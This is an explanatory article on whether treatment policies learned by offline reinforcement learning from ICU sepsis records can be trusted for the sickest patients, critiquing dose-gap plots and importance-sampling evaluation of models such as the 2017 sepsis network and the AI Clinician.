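# Can treatment policies learned from intensive care records be trusted for the sickest patients?

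## How a treatment policy is learned from ICU records, and why the sickest patients are thinly covered

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a rule for making a series of decisions from the outcomes of earlier decisions. Over the past decade, researchers have applied it to intensive care unit (ICU) records, hoping to find rules that recommend drugs and fluids for individual patients. Such a rule, called a policy, maps a patient's recorded condition to a recommended treatment. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, counted 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them about drug dosing. Many such studies concern sepsis.

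Consider a 66-year-old woman in the ICU with pneumonia, whose blood pressure has started to fall. Besides antibiotics, her main treatments are intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure (norepinephrine is the usual first choice). Her clinicians choose an amount of each, watch her for four hours, and decide again. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. She would be in septic shock, the form with hospital mortality above 40%, if despite enough fluid she needed a vasopressor to hold her mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg and her blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, stayed above 2 mmol/L.

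Clinicians grade how sick a patient is with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24. Low blood pressure alone adds 1 point for circulation, but higher circulation scores depend on drugs. Norepinephrine at up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute adds 3 points, and a higher dose adds 4. A high SOFA score therefore partly reflects treatment. A patient on none of the drugs the score counts can get at most 1 point for circulation, and would need at least 15 of the 20 points from the other five systems to score over 15.

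Most of the records in this field come from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a database of de-identified patient records that researchers can use after completing some training and signing an agreement. MIMIC-III covers about 43,000 critical care patients from 2001 to 2012, and the current version, MIMIC-IV, covers admissions from 2008 to 2022. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 2,315 (13%) died. Its set-up is typical enough to explain the method.

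### States, treatments, rewards and Q-values

Raghu and colleagues divided each patient's stay into four-hour windows, from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, giving at most 18 decisions per patient. Four-hour windows are a convention, used in 11 of the 13 earlier sepsis studies listed in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025).

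The patient's condition in one window is her state. For Raghu and colleagues it consists of 48 numbers: age, SOFA score, blood pressure, lactate, urine output and so on, each an average or a sum over the four hours. The treatment is the action, and there are 25 possible actions, because five levels of fluid combine with five levels of vasopressor. Researchers draw the limits in different ways. Those of Sun and Tang, converted to a four-hour window, give an idea of the doses:

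| Level | Fluid in four hours | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 mL to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 mL to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

The reward is a number that scores what happened to the patient. Raghu and colleagues gave +15 for survival and −15 for death at the end of the record. Along the way, they also gave 0.25 for a 2-point fall in the SOFA score and about 1.5 for a 1 mmol/L fall in lactate. Sun and Tang scored only the final outcome, giving 100 for survival and 0 for death.

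What the computer has to estimate is the Q-value: the long-run outcome to expect from giving a certain treatment now and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the Q-value at one time step to the Q-values at the next:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s'\mid s,a)}\left[\,r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here *s* is the woman's state now and *a* is the treatment she gets. The reward for the coming four hours is *r*, and *s′* is her state at the end of them. Patients in the same state respond differently to the same treatment, so *s′* is uncertain; *T* gives the probability of each possible *s′*, and 𝔼 is the average over them. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count a little less (Sun and Tang set it at 0.99 for learning). The last term is the Q-value of the best of the 25 treatments four hours from now. The asterisk marks the values of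 the best possible policy, which gives the treatment with the highest Q-value in every state.

Nobody knows *T*, but the records contain many single steps, each with a state, a treatment, a reward and the state that followed. The computer starts from arbitrary Q-values. For each batch of recorded steps, it calculates *r* plus the discounted maximum and moves its estimate of *Q(s,a)* toward that number. Raghu and colleagues ran 80,000 batches of 32 steps through a neural network. The maximum does not come from the records, because it is taken over all 25 treatments in state *s′*, including any that no clinician ever gave to a patient in that state.

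### Learning without trying anything

In other fields, reinforcement learning works by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Neurocritical and Neurosurgical Care* (Liu, Qiao and Altinel, 2021) gives the textbook example of a program that pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on it, and restarts whenever the pole falls. Researchers may not experiment on septic patients this way, so they use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy only from past records.

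This loss matters because it leaves the program's overestimates uncorrected. When a program balancing a pole overrates a push to the left, it pushes left, the pole falls, and the estimate comes down. But if a program overrates two litres of fluid for the woman with pneumonia, nobody gives her the fluid, so there is no outcome to correct the estimate. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) acknowledges this problem in its own model, noting that further online training would correct such errors in other applications.

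The quality of a Q-value therefore depends on which treatments clinicians gave. Support, also called overlap or positivity, is how often the records contain a given treatment for patients in a given condition. At a minimum, every treatment being compared must have a probability above zero in that condition. Liu, Qiao and Altinel describe how a policy can go wrong when this requirement isn't met. Physicians always give concentrated saline to patients with severely low blood sodium, and some of these patients still fail to improve. Because no such patient went untreated, the records contain failures under concentrated saline but none under "no action", and the algorithm may recommend "no action".

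A neural network still produces a Q-value for "no action" by extrapolating, perhaps from milder cases in which taking no action did no harm. Extrapolation error is the error in the Q-value of a treatment that the records rarely or never show for similar patients. Simpler models also have this problem. The 2021 sepsis model sorts patients into a fixed number of clusters of roughly equal size and keeps one Q-value for each combination of cluster and treatment, but some combinations contain very few cases. Unusual patients are also assigned to the nearest cluster, even if they barely resemble its other members.

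Support for a treatment depends on how often patients in a particular condition received it, so totals over a whole dataset can be falsely reassuring. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) reports that in a MIMIC-III sepsis cohort the most common of the 25 treatments made up 27.1% of the records and the least common still made up 1.9%. These figures pool patients of every severity, so they don't show how often the sickest patients received each treatment.

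### Why the highest Q-value tends to be too high

Even when the records include some similar patients who received a treatment, its estimated Q-value is off by chance. A policy that picks the treatment with the highest Q-value can therefore pick one because chance error made its value too high, not only because it helps patients.

Suppose that all 25 treatments are equally good: whichever one a patient gets, she has a 50% chance of survival. Take a single decision, with a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, so that the Q-value is just the chance of survival. The computer estimates it for each treatment as the share of survivors among the patients who got that treatment. With *n* patients per treatment the standard error of that share, its typical distance from the truth, is

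$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{n}}$$

The standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 400 patients and 10 points with 25. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of 25 independent estimates with roughly normal errors is on average almost two standard errors above the truth. With 400 patients per treatment, the best-looking treatment therefore has an estimated survival of about 55%, which is 5 points too high. With 25 patients per treatment, the estimate is about 70%, which is 20 points too high. The policy then recommends a treatment with an estimated benefit of 20 points and a true benefit of zero.

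The problem is worse in real records, which mix common treatments with rare ones. Suppose 5 of the 25 treatments have 400 patients each, the other 20 have 25 each, and true survival is still 50% for all of them. The treatment with the highest estimated survival will be one of the rare ones more than 99% of the time, because estimates based on 25 patients vary much more than estimates based on 400. Picking the highest Q-value therefore partly selects for treatments with little data.

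*Towards Effective Patient Simulators* describes a real case of this problem in GYMIC, a simulator of septic patients learned from a dataset of limited size. A few treatments occurred only a handful of times in that dataset, always with a good outcome, and in the simulator they became "silver bullets" that guarantee survival. The same treatments could seriously harm a real patient.

A standard error next to each Q-value would give some warning when the estimate rests on little data. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) estimates a distribution for each Q-value in MIMIC-III sepsis data, and the distribution is relatively wide for rarely observed states. Simply choosing the treatment with the highest Q-value ignores this spread.

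Q-values often come out too high, so Raghu and colleagues used a common remedy in which one network chooses the next treatment and a second network estimates its value. This helps when the two networks err independently, but the second network is a delayed copy of the first, and both learn from the same patients. If the records contain eight patients who survived an unusual treatment by luck, both networks can overestimate that treatment's value.

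The Bellman equation then carries the error back to earlier decisions. The estimate for a noon treatment uses the highest Q-value in each state the treatment can lead to at four o'clock, so if one of those values is inflated, the noon estimate is too. Suppose the woman could be in a severe state at four o'clock for which the records hold few patients. Her true chance of survival in that state is 50%, but the highest Q-value there is 70%. At noon her clinicians can choose treatment A or treatment B. Treatment A leads to the severe state half of the time and otherwise to a milder, well-recorded state with 80% survival. Treatment B avoids the severe state and has 70% survival. The true value of A is the average of 50% and 80%, which is 65%, so B is better. The computer instead averages 70% and 80%, gets 75%, and recommends A.

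At noon the woman was not yet among the sickest, and the records for patients like her may have been plentiful. The advice is wrong because the severe state further on looked survivable. Discounting does little to shrink an error like this as it passes back to earlier decisions. With γ at 0.99, an error at the last of 18 decisions still has 84% of its size when it reaches the first, if the recorded paths lead there. The maximum taken at each earlier step can also add new error.

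### Scarcity, uniform treatment and confounding

The sickest patients are thinly covered for more than one reason, the most obvious being that there are few of them. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports first-day scores on the original SOFA scale for 337,972 ICU admissions in the United States, Italy and France. Only 2,763 (0.8%) scored over 15, while 194,629 (58%) scored under 5. In the ICU, 61% of the high scorers died, compared with 3% of the low scorers. A sepsis cohort should have a larger share of high scores, because these are general ICU patients and the analysis counted missing measurements as normal, which lowers scores.

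If 2,763 patients were spread evenly over 25 treatments, each treatment would have about 110. By the arithmetic above, the best-looking treatment would still appear about 9 points better than it is, and finding that many patients would take a third of a million admissions. If 4% of patients in a cohort of 17,898 scored over 15, five times the share in the general ICU population, there would be about 700 such patients, or 29 per treatment, which is close to the bad case in the example. Each patient contributes several four-hour windows, but these all share one outcome, so they add less information than the same number of separate patients would.

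Collecting more records solves the problem of scarcity, but modelling assumptions can also let researchers learn more from the records they have. In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023) write the Q-value as a sum of one term for each drug. With five dose levels for each of two drugs, this leaves 9 numbers to estimate per state instead of 25. The estimates are biased, however, if the effect of fluid depends on the vasopressor dose in ways that a sum cannot express.

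Clinicians give a vasopressor when a patient's circulation is collapsing, so the records may include thousands of severe patients who received the drug and almost none who didn't. Raghu and colleagues observed that physicians seldom prescribed vasopressors except at very high SOFA scores. The scoring rule strengthens this pattern, because the drug itself raises the score. If clinicians never withhold the drug from patients in some condition, more records of the same practice will not add any untreated patients. If they withhold it from 2 patients in 100, more records will add untreated patients, but these are unlikely to be a random sample. One may be a dying man whose family and doctors have agreed to stop treatment, and another may have improved before the infusion began.

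Sicker patients get more treatment, which makes treatment look harmful. This bias is called confounding by indication. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring*, followed 11,892 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV who had received drugs to support the circulation during their first day in the ICU. Mortality was 11.30% in the group with the lowest peak dose and 47.45% in the group with the highest. Huang and colleagues explicitly warn against interpreting this difference as an effect of the drugs.

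A Q-value is a better comparison than that because it compares patients in the same recorded state. The remaining bias comes from what the clinician saw but the database lacks, such as mottled skin or a rapid fall in blood pressure hidden by a four-hour average. Suppose 2,000 patients share one recorded state, but half are moderately ill and half are gravely ill. Compared with a low dose, a high dose raises survival from 80% to 85% in the moderately ill and from 40% to 45% in the gravely ill. Clinicians, who can see the difference, give the high dose to 200 of the moderately ill patients and 800 of the gravely ill, and the low dose to the rest. Of the 1,000 patients on the high dose, 530 survive, compared with 720 of the 1,000 on the low dose. A treatment that raises survival by 5 points in both groups therefore appears to lower it by 19. With 2 million patients in the same proportions, the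 standard error would be smaller, but the estimate would be just as wrong.

For the sickest patients, these errors can favor the same choice. Clinicians rarely withhold a vasopressor from these patients, so the Q-value for withholding has the largest random error and is the most likely to come out highest by chance. Confounding also makes withholding look better than it is.

Simple counts can reveal some of these problems before anyone trains a policy. Counting the patients in each severity regime, such as all time steps with a SOFA score over 15, shows where data are scarce. Counting how often each of the 25 treatments was given within that regime shows whether patients were treated uniformly, which the regime's total would miss. Neither count can detect confounding by indication. In the example just given, each dose had 1,000 patients, yet the ranking of the doses was backwards. Detecting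 this confounding requires information on why clinicians chose the treatments they did, or a trial that randomly assigns patients to the policy or to usual care, which is the test Liu, Qiao and Altinel call for.

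## The 2017 sepsis model whose authors advised against using it for the sickest patients

In an early case of researchers doubting their own policy, Raghu and colleagues concluded that it might not be reasonable to use their sepsis model for patients with a SOFA score over 15, even for decision support, where the system recommends and a clinician decides. They had compared the model's recommendations with clinicians' decisions at three levels of severity. They doubted the model for the sickest patients because its recommendations looked unlike what clinicians had done, and because patients whose treatment happened to match the recommendations did not have the lowest mortality. The caution was justified, but the mortality comparison is weak evidence for it, and it also made the researchers too hopeful about moderately ill patients.

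### Results in three severity regimes

Every four hours, the model chooses one of the five fluid levels and one of the five vasopressor levels described above. Level 0 means no dose, and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the non-zero doses in the records.

A dueling double-deep Q-network estimates the Q-values. "Double" refers to the second network described above, which is meant to limit overestimation. "Dueling" means that the network estimates each Q-value in two parts:

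$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+A(s,a)$$

*V(s)* is the value of the patient's underlying condition, and *A(s,a)*, the advantage, is how much better or worse treatment *a* is than the alternatives. A patient close to discharge has a high *V* under almost any treatment. A patient in deep shock has a low *V*, and the recommendation depends entirely on differences in *A*. If clinicians gave nearly all such patients high doses, the records contain little data for estimating those differences.

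Raghu and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the patients and examined the policy on the other 20%, about 3,580 people. They sorted time steps into three severity regimes by SOFA score (under 5, 5 to 15, and over 15), so one patient can appear in all three as she gets worse or recovers. For each regime, they drew one histogram of the treatments clinicians gave and another of the treatments the model recommended.

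In the low and medium regimes, clinicians seldom gave vasopressors and the model seldom recommended them. In the high regime, clinicians gave them often, and the two histograms did not match. Raghu and colleagues do not describe the mismatch in detail, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the policy recommended lower doses of both fluid and vasopressor for the severely ill.

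Raghu and colleagues thought the likely reason was that "only very few data points" were available at high scores. Their text does not say how many time steps had a score over 15 or how many patients contributed them, so a reader cannot judge how severe the shortage was. If 4% of patients reached such a score, as in the rough estimate above, the test set would contain about 140 such patients.

Their second analysis plotted mortality against the dose gap, the difference between the dose the policy recommended and the dose the clinician gave. For every time step in the test set, they calculated the gap for each drug and noted whether the patient eventually died in the hospital. They then grouped time steps with similar gaps and calculated the mortality in each group. The plot is U-shaped when mortality is lowest at a gap of zero and rises on both sides. The idea is that if patients did best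 when their clinicians happened to do what the policy recommended, the policy is probably good.

At medium severity, mortality was lowest when the gap was zero and rose as the gap widened, which Raghu and colleagues took as a sign of the policy's "potential validity". At high severity, mortality was not lowest at zero. They again suggested a lack of data as the reason, and added that it may be hard to learn a strong policy for severely septic patients. They left out the plots for low severity because few of those patients died and mortality hardly varied with the dose.

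### The earlier companion paper

The division by severity was new. A few months earlier, in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) studied the same 17,898 patients with a similar network but drew the dose-gap plot for all of them together. The earlier network used 47 features and received a reward only at the end of the stay. They read the low mortality at a dose gap of zero as evidence of "the validity of the learned policy", without the word "potential".

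They also estimated that their policies could reduce hospital mortality by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 13.7%. The range seems to come from the margins of error. Estimated mortality was 13.9% (±0.5) under the clinicians and 11.2% (±0.4) under the better of two learned policies, a difference of 2.7 points. The difference reaches 3.6 only if the clinicians' true figure is at the top of its range and the policy's is at the bottom of its own. The later paper has no such figure and warns that its value estimates may be unreliable.

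One of the two learned policies in the companion paper used the 47 features directly, and the other used a compressed version of them from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to summarize its input. The autoencoder policy had the lower estimated mortality, 11.2% against 12.8%. But it did badly on the dose-gap plot for fluids, where mortality fell as the gap grew. The other policy's plot had a clear dip in mortality at zero. At least for fluids, the two measures ranked the policies in opposite orders, and Raghu and colleagues had no third measure to settle which was better.

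The shortage of very sick patients had already caused a problem when the researchers estimated mortality in that paper. They converted a policy's expected return (its total discounted reward) into a mortality rate by plotting observed mortality against expected return. Mortality should fall steadily as the return rises, but it did not at the lowest returns, and they blamed the small number of examples there.

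### Never treating anyone can produce the same plot

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. The 900 mild ones get no vasopressor, and 5% of them die. The 100 severe ones get a high dose, and 40% of them die. Suppose also that a policy recommends no vasopressor for anyone. The gap between the recommended dose and the dose given is zero for the mild patients and large for the severe ones, so a plot of mortality against this gap shows 5% at zero and 40% at the far end. Under the usual interpretation, this plot would mean that withholding vasopressors from everyone is an excellent policy.

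This plot would look the same whether or not the drug works, because it shows only which patients got the drug and how many of them died. If 60 of the 100 severe patients would have died without the drug, never treating would raise total deaths from 85 to 105. If only 20 would have died without it, never treating would lower the total to 65.

Dividing patients by severity reduces this problem but does not remove it. The medium regime covers SOFA scores from 5 to 15, so severity still varies widely within it. If the 900 patients have scores near 6 and the 100 have scores near 14, the whole example fits inside the regime. Raghu and colleagues' model recommended vasopressors sparingly at medium severity, so its plot should show low mortality near a dose difference of zero whether or not its recommendations were good.

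Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed that this happens with real records. The group included Matthieu Komorowski and Leo Anthony Celi, who had also worked on the 2017 model. They learned a policy from 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Its dose-gap plots had the familiar U shape, with the lowest mortality at a gap of zero. But a policy that picks treatments at random and one that never treats also produced U shapes. For vasopressors, the curves of all three policies were indistinguishable.

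The curve for never treating has this shape because sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. Gottesman and colleagues traced the same curve for random treatment to the way researchers divide doses into quartiles. Most doses in the records are small and a few are very large, so three of the four quartiles lie close to zero.

As a made-up example, suppose vasopressor doses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The median doses of the four quartiles, which serve as levels 1 to 4, are then about 0.03, 0.09, 0.20 and 0.42, while one dose in a thousand exceeds 1.38. For a patient who received a dose of 1.0, the gap between that dose and the recommended one is 1.0 if a policy recommends nothing, 0.97 if it recommends level 1, and 0.80 if it recommends level 3. These gaps are hard to tell apart on an axis long enough for the largest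 doses. Only level 4 reduces the gap much, to 0.58, and a random policy picks that level one time in five. For most patients, random treatment therefore has nearly the same gap as no treatment.

Gottesman and colleagues did not separate these plots by severity, so they did not prove that the medium-severity result from 2017 was an artifact. But the 2017 model used the same quartiles on records from the same database. Raghu and colleagues also did not plot a never-treating policy for comparison, so the dip at zero is not evidence that the policy was good. Gottesman and colleagues advised against using such plots and recommended having expert clinicians check whether a policy makes sense.

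### Why the plot cannot condemn a policy either

Even a good policy can produce a plot in which mortality is higher when clinicians agree with it. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with SOFA scores over 15, a high vasopressor dose lowers every patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points compared with a low dose, so the policy correctly recommends the high dose for all of them. Clinicians give the high dose to the 80 who look worst, of whom 40 die, and a low dose to the 20 who seem to be improving, of whom 5 die. Mortality is therefore 50% among patients treated as the policy recommends and 25% among the rest. Yet following the policy for those other 20 patients would have reduced their expected deaths from 5 to 4.

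Chance could also explain why the lowest mortality in the high-severity plot was not at a gap of zero. If the test set had about 140 such patients, split evenly into five gap groups, each group would have 28. With a true mortality of 50%, the standard error in each group would be about 9 percentage points, so a group could easily have the lowest mortality by luck.

The number of points on the plot overstates the amount of evidence, because all of one patient's time steps share an outcome. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, the average ICU stay was 13 time steps. Suppose one gap group contains 130 time steps from 10 patients, 4 of whom died. If the time steps are treated as 130 independent observations, a mortality of 40% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 10 patients as the observations, it is about 15 percentage points. Patients with long stays also count more than patients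 who died on the first day, for no medical reason.

One patient's time steps are usually scattered over several gap groups. If a man dies after his clinicians agreed with the policy for two days and departed from it only in his last four hours, his death counts in the zero-gap group once for every time step in which they agreed. The groups' mortality rates therefore depend on each other. Researchers can calculate more realistic margins of error by resampling whole patients instead of single time steps, but this doesn't correct for differences in how sick the patients in each group were.

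Researchers have nevertheless kept using the plot. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* adopts it from Raghu and colleagues to evaluate another sepsis policy, and again reports the lowest mortality at a gap of zero. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) extends the idea to other drugs, relating mortality to how closely clinicians agreed with each of two policies. Closer agreement with the policy that tended to prescribe lower doses was associated with lower mortality, and the sedative propofol contributed much of that association. For the other policy, closer agreement on propofol was associated with higher mortality.

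If sicker patients receive more propofol, confounding by indication would produce this pattern by itself, because the patients whose doses agreed with a low-dose policy would be the less ill ones. The sedation researchers checked whether agreement was related to a comorbidity index, but such an index summarizes a patient's other illnesses. Two patients with the same index can differ greatly in how close they are to death that day.

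*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) has a more careful version, which adjusts the outcomes by regression and includes a random policy as a control. Distance from the learned policy was strongly associated with mortality risk (a coefficient of 0.48). Associations for the random policy were weak or inconsistent, which answers part of the 2018 critique. A policy of never treating would be a harder control, because its distance from the clinicians' decisions is the amount of treatment they gave. That amount rises with severity, and regression can adjust only for the severity recorded in the database.

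Bad policies are also useful controls for other evaluation measures. *Position* (2024) describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, and in some of them random baselines scored higher than learned policies.

### Too few severe patients, or too few untreated ones

The mismatch between the 2017 histograms at high severity is more informative than the plot, which is largely inconclusive. Raghu and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the small number of severe cases. Riachi and colleagues contrast this with an explanation from Gottesman and colleagues, whose own policies had recommended minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most of these patients get aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. The records contain no untreated severe patients, so the algorithm makes the same error as in the low blood sodium example above. More records would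 include more severe patients, but they would not correct this error if all of those patients were treated.

Riachi and colleagues also blame the reward, which they say penalizes high SOFA scores and so makes aggressive treatment of severe patients look worse. This is probably a minor factor. The formula that Raghu and colleagues used subtracts 0.025 for each time step in which the score stays the same, whether at 3 or at 18. Over 18 time steps this adds up to 0.45, while the rewards for survival (+15) and death (−15) differ by 30. Gottesman and colleagues gave no reward before the end of the stay, and their policies still recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

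Lu, Shahn and colleagues found the same problem with a different set-up in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020). They trained the same type of network on 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, but with one-hour time steps, a summary of each patient's whole history, and a reward for lowering the predicted risk of death within 30 days. The network rarely recommended the maximum doses of both drugs for high-risk patients, although physicians commonly gave them. For patients with SOFA scores under 5, the network was 5 to 7 times more likely to recommend a vasopressor than physicians were to give one.

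A shortage of patients does not explain this pattern well. Random errors from small samples should sometimes make doses too high for the sickest patients, but all three research groups found doses that were too low. They all used MIMIC-III, so their findings do not independently confirm one another. The network also over-treated mild cases, which are not scarce in ICU records. Clinicians rarely gave high doses to mild patients or low doses to severe ones, and the network favored these rare treatments in both cases, which is what extrapolation error would produce.

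Lu and colleagues suggest confounding by indication as another cause. It could explain the low doses for severe patients, because it makes treatment look harmful, but it does not easily explain the high doses for mild ones. A patient with a low severity score who still gets a vasopressor is probably sicker than her score indicates, and this should make the drug look harmful in mild patients too.

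They also found that the recommendations depended on choices with no medical meaning. When they retrained the network from different random starting values, the resulting policies had similar estimated values, but their vasopressor recommendations varied considerably. When they left past treatments out of the patient's state, as Raghu and colleagues had done, the network recommended a vasopressor at every time step. Whether one trained model's recommendations match clinicians' decisions may therefore be partly an accident of that training run.

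### Disagreement as a reason to look further

In the follow-up *Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu (2019) measured the disagreement using the total variation distance instead of judging it from histograms. This distance is 0 when two policies choose treatments with the same probabilities and 1 when they never choose the same treatment. If a policy recommends only one treatment for a given state, the distance is the probability that clinicians would choose a different one.

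| Policy | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 0.745 | 0.715 | 0.811 |
| Tabular Q-learning | 0.724 | 0.703 | 0.782 |
| Never treat | 0.775 | 0.739 | 0.786 |
| Random treatment | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.928 |

Both learned policies matched clinicians' choices least closely at high severity. Clinicians would have chosen the deep Q-network's recommendation roughly 28% of the time at medium severity and 19% at high severity. At high severity, the network matched clinicians less closely than a policy of never treating did. The figures for the sickest patients are uncertain because Raghu estimated what clinicians would do from the 250 most similar cases in the records, and for an unusually sick patient some of those cases may be much milder. This could make never treating look closer to normal practice than it is.

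A large distance from clinicians' choices shows where to check how much data supports a recommendation. It does not show that the policy is wrong, since a policy that always matched clinicians could never improve on them. Suppose the policy recommends no vasopressor for a patient with a SOFA score of 17. If 2 of the 200 most similar patients went without one, the recommendation depends on those two people and on whatever the network extrapolated from milder cases. A clinician has good reason to ignore it, whatever its Q-value. Later researchers built checks like this into their systems, or kept the policy close to what clinicians do.

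If 60 of the 200 patients went without a vasopressor, the recommendation to withhold it is worth examining. Clinicians may be over-treating some patients in this group. Or the 60 may have been less ill in a way the database does not record, in which case the policy would withhold the drug from patients who need it.

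## The AI Clinician: how few records support the value claimed for a policy

Counting how many similar patients received a treatment tests only one recommendation at a time. To claim that a whole policy would save lives, researchers have to estimate how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed it at every decision, and few patients in any database were treated that way throughout. The best-known claim of this kind is for the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues estimated that its treatments were on average reliably better than those of human clinicians. Their study included 96,156 ICU admissions, but the estimate almost certainly depends on a small fraction of them, and very little on the sickest patients.

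### From 750 patient states to one policy

Komorowski and colleagues developed the policy on 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III. As in the 2017 model, each record has up to 18 four-hour windows, and there are 25 possible treatments. The main difference is in the states, which were made by a clustering algorithm that sorted the windows into 750 groups with similar measurements. Each group became one state, and two extra states stand for death and discharge. The researchers avoided using more than 1,000 states because many would have contained very few patients.

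They then counted what happened after each treatment in each state. If 200 patients in one state got a certain treatment and 30 of them were in a second state four hours later, the estimated probability of that move is 15%. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. An algorithm called policy iteration used these numbers to find the best treatment for every state. It starts from a random policy, calculates the Q-values under that policy, switches each state to the treatment with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

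To limit extrapolation error, the researchers let the policy choose only among treatments that clinicians had given relatively often, and they excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. This prevents the policy from recommending treatments nobody had tried, but five observations are still very few. If half of all patients survive, an estimate of the survival rate from five patients has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and the algorithm then picks the treatment with the highest estimated value.

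The researchers also excluded patients whose clinicians seemed to have stopped trying to save them, defined as those whose vasopressor had stopped by the end of the record and who died within 24 hours. The aim is sensible, but the criterion depends on the outcome. Among severely ill patients taken off the drug, it removes those who died within a day and keeps those who survived, so stopping a vasopressor may look safer than it was.

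The researchers repeated the procedure 500 times, each time learning a policy from a random 80% of the admissions and evaluating it on the other 20%. They kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound and tested it on a second database, Philips's eICU Research Institute database (eRI), which had 79,073 eligible sepsis admissions to 128 ICUs. Survival at 90 days was not available in eRI, so they used death in hospital instead.

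On a scale from −100 to +100, the AI policy had a median estimated value of 84.5 in the second database (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7), compared with 56.9 for the clinicians (54.7 to 58.8). The policy recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while clinicians gave them 17% of the time. It also recommended less fluid than clinicians gave. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, the same kind of dose-gap evidence that proved weak for the 2017 model.

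Wighton wrote in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London's announcement, that the system had learned from the records of about 100,000 patients. In fact, it had learned from about 13,700 admissions. The researchers used the rest to select and test the policy, and the number that informed its estimated value is much smaller still.

### How off-policy evaluation works

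Off-policy evaluation estimates from old records how a policy would have performed if clinicians had followed it. Komorowski and colleagues did this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy recommends.

The first step is to estimate how likely clinicians were to give each treatment in each state. Then, for every decision in a patient's record, the researchers divide the probability that the policy would choose the treatment she got by the probability that clinicians would choose it. Her importance weight is the product of these ratios over her whole stay:

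$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi_e(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}$$

Here *i* is the patient, *T* the number of decisions, π_e the policy under evaluation and π_b the clinicians' own behavior. Suppose a patient has two decisions and the policy names a single treatment at each. At noon she gets the named treatment, which clinicians choose 40% of the time in her state, so the ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5. At four o'clock she gets the named treatment again, which clinicians choose 60% of the time in her state, so the ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Her weight is the product of the two ratios, about 4.2, because she also represents patients in her situation whose clinicians chose other treatments. If her clinicians had departed from the policy at four o'clock, the second ratio and her weight would both have been zero.

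Weighted importance sampling then takes a weighted average of the outcomes:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*G* is the patient's total discounted reward. (The formula for the AI Clinician differs slightly but is equivalent when all stays have the same length.) Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of outcomes that patients had. Plain importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead, and Gottesman and colleagues found that on sepsis data it produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. However, the weighted version is biased. If only one patient has a weight above zero, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

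Effective sample size measures how many patients the weighted average really depends on:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If five patients have equal weights and everyone else has zero, the effective sample size is 5. If the five weights are instead 100, 10, 10, 10 and 10, it falls to about 1.9 (140² divided by 10,400), because one patient has most of the weight.

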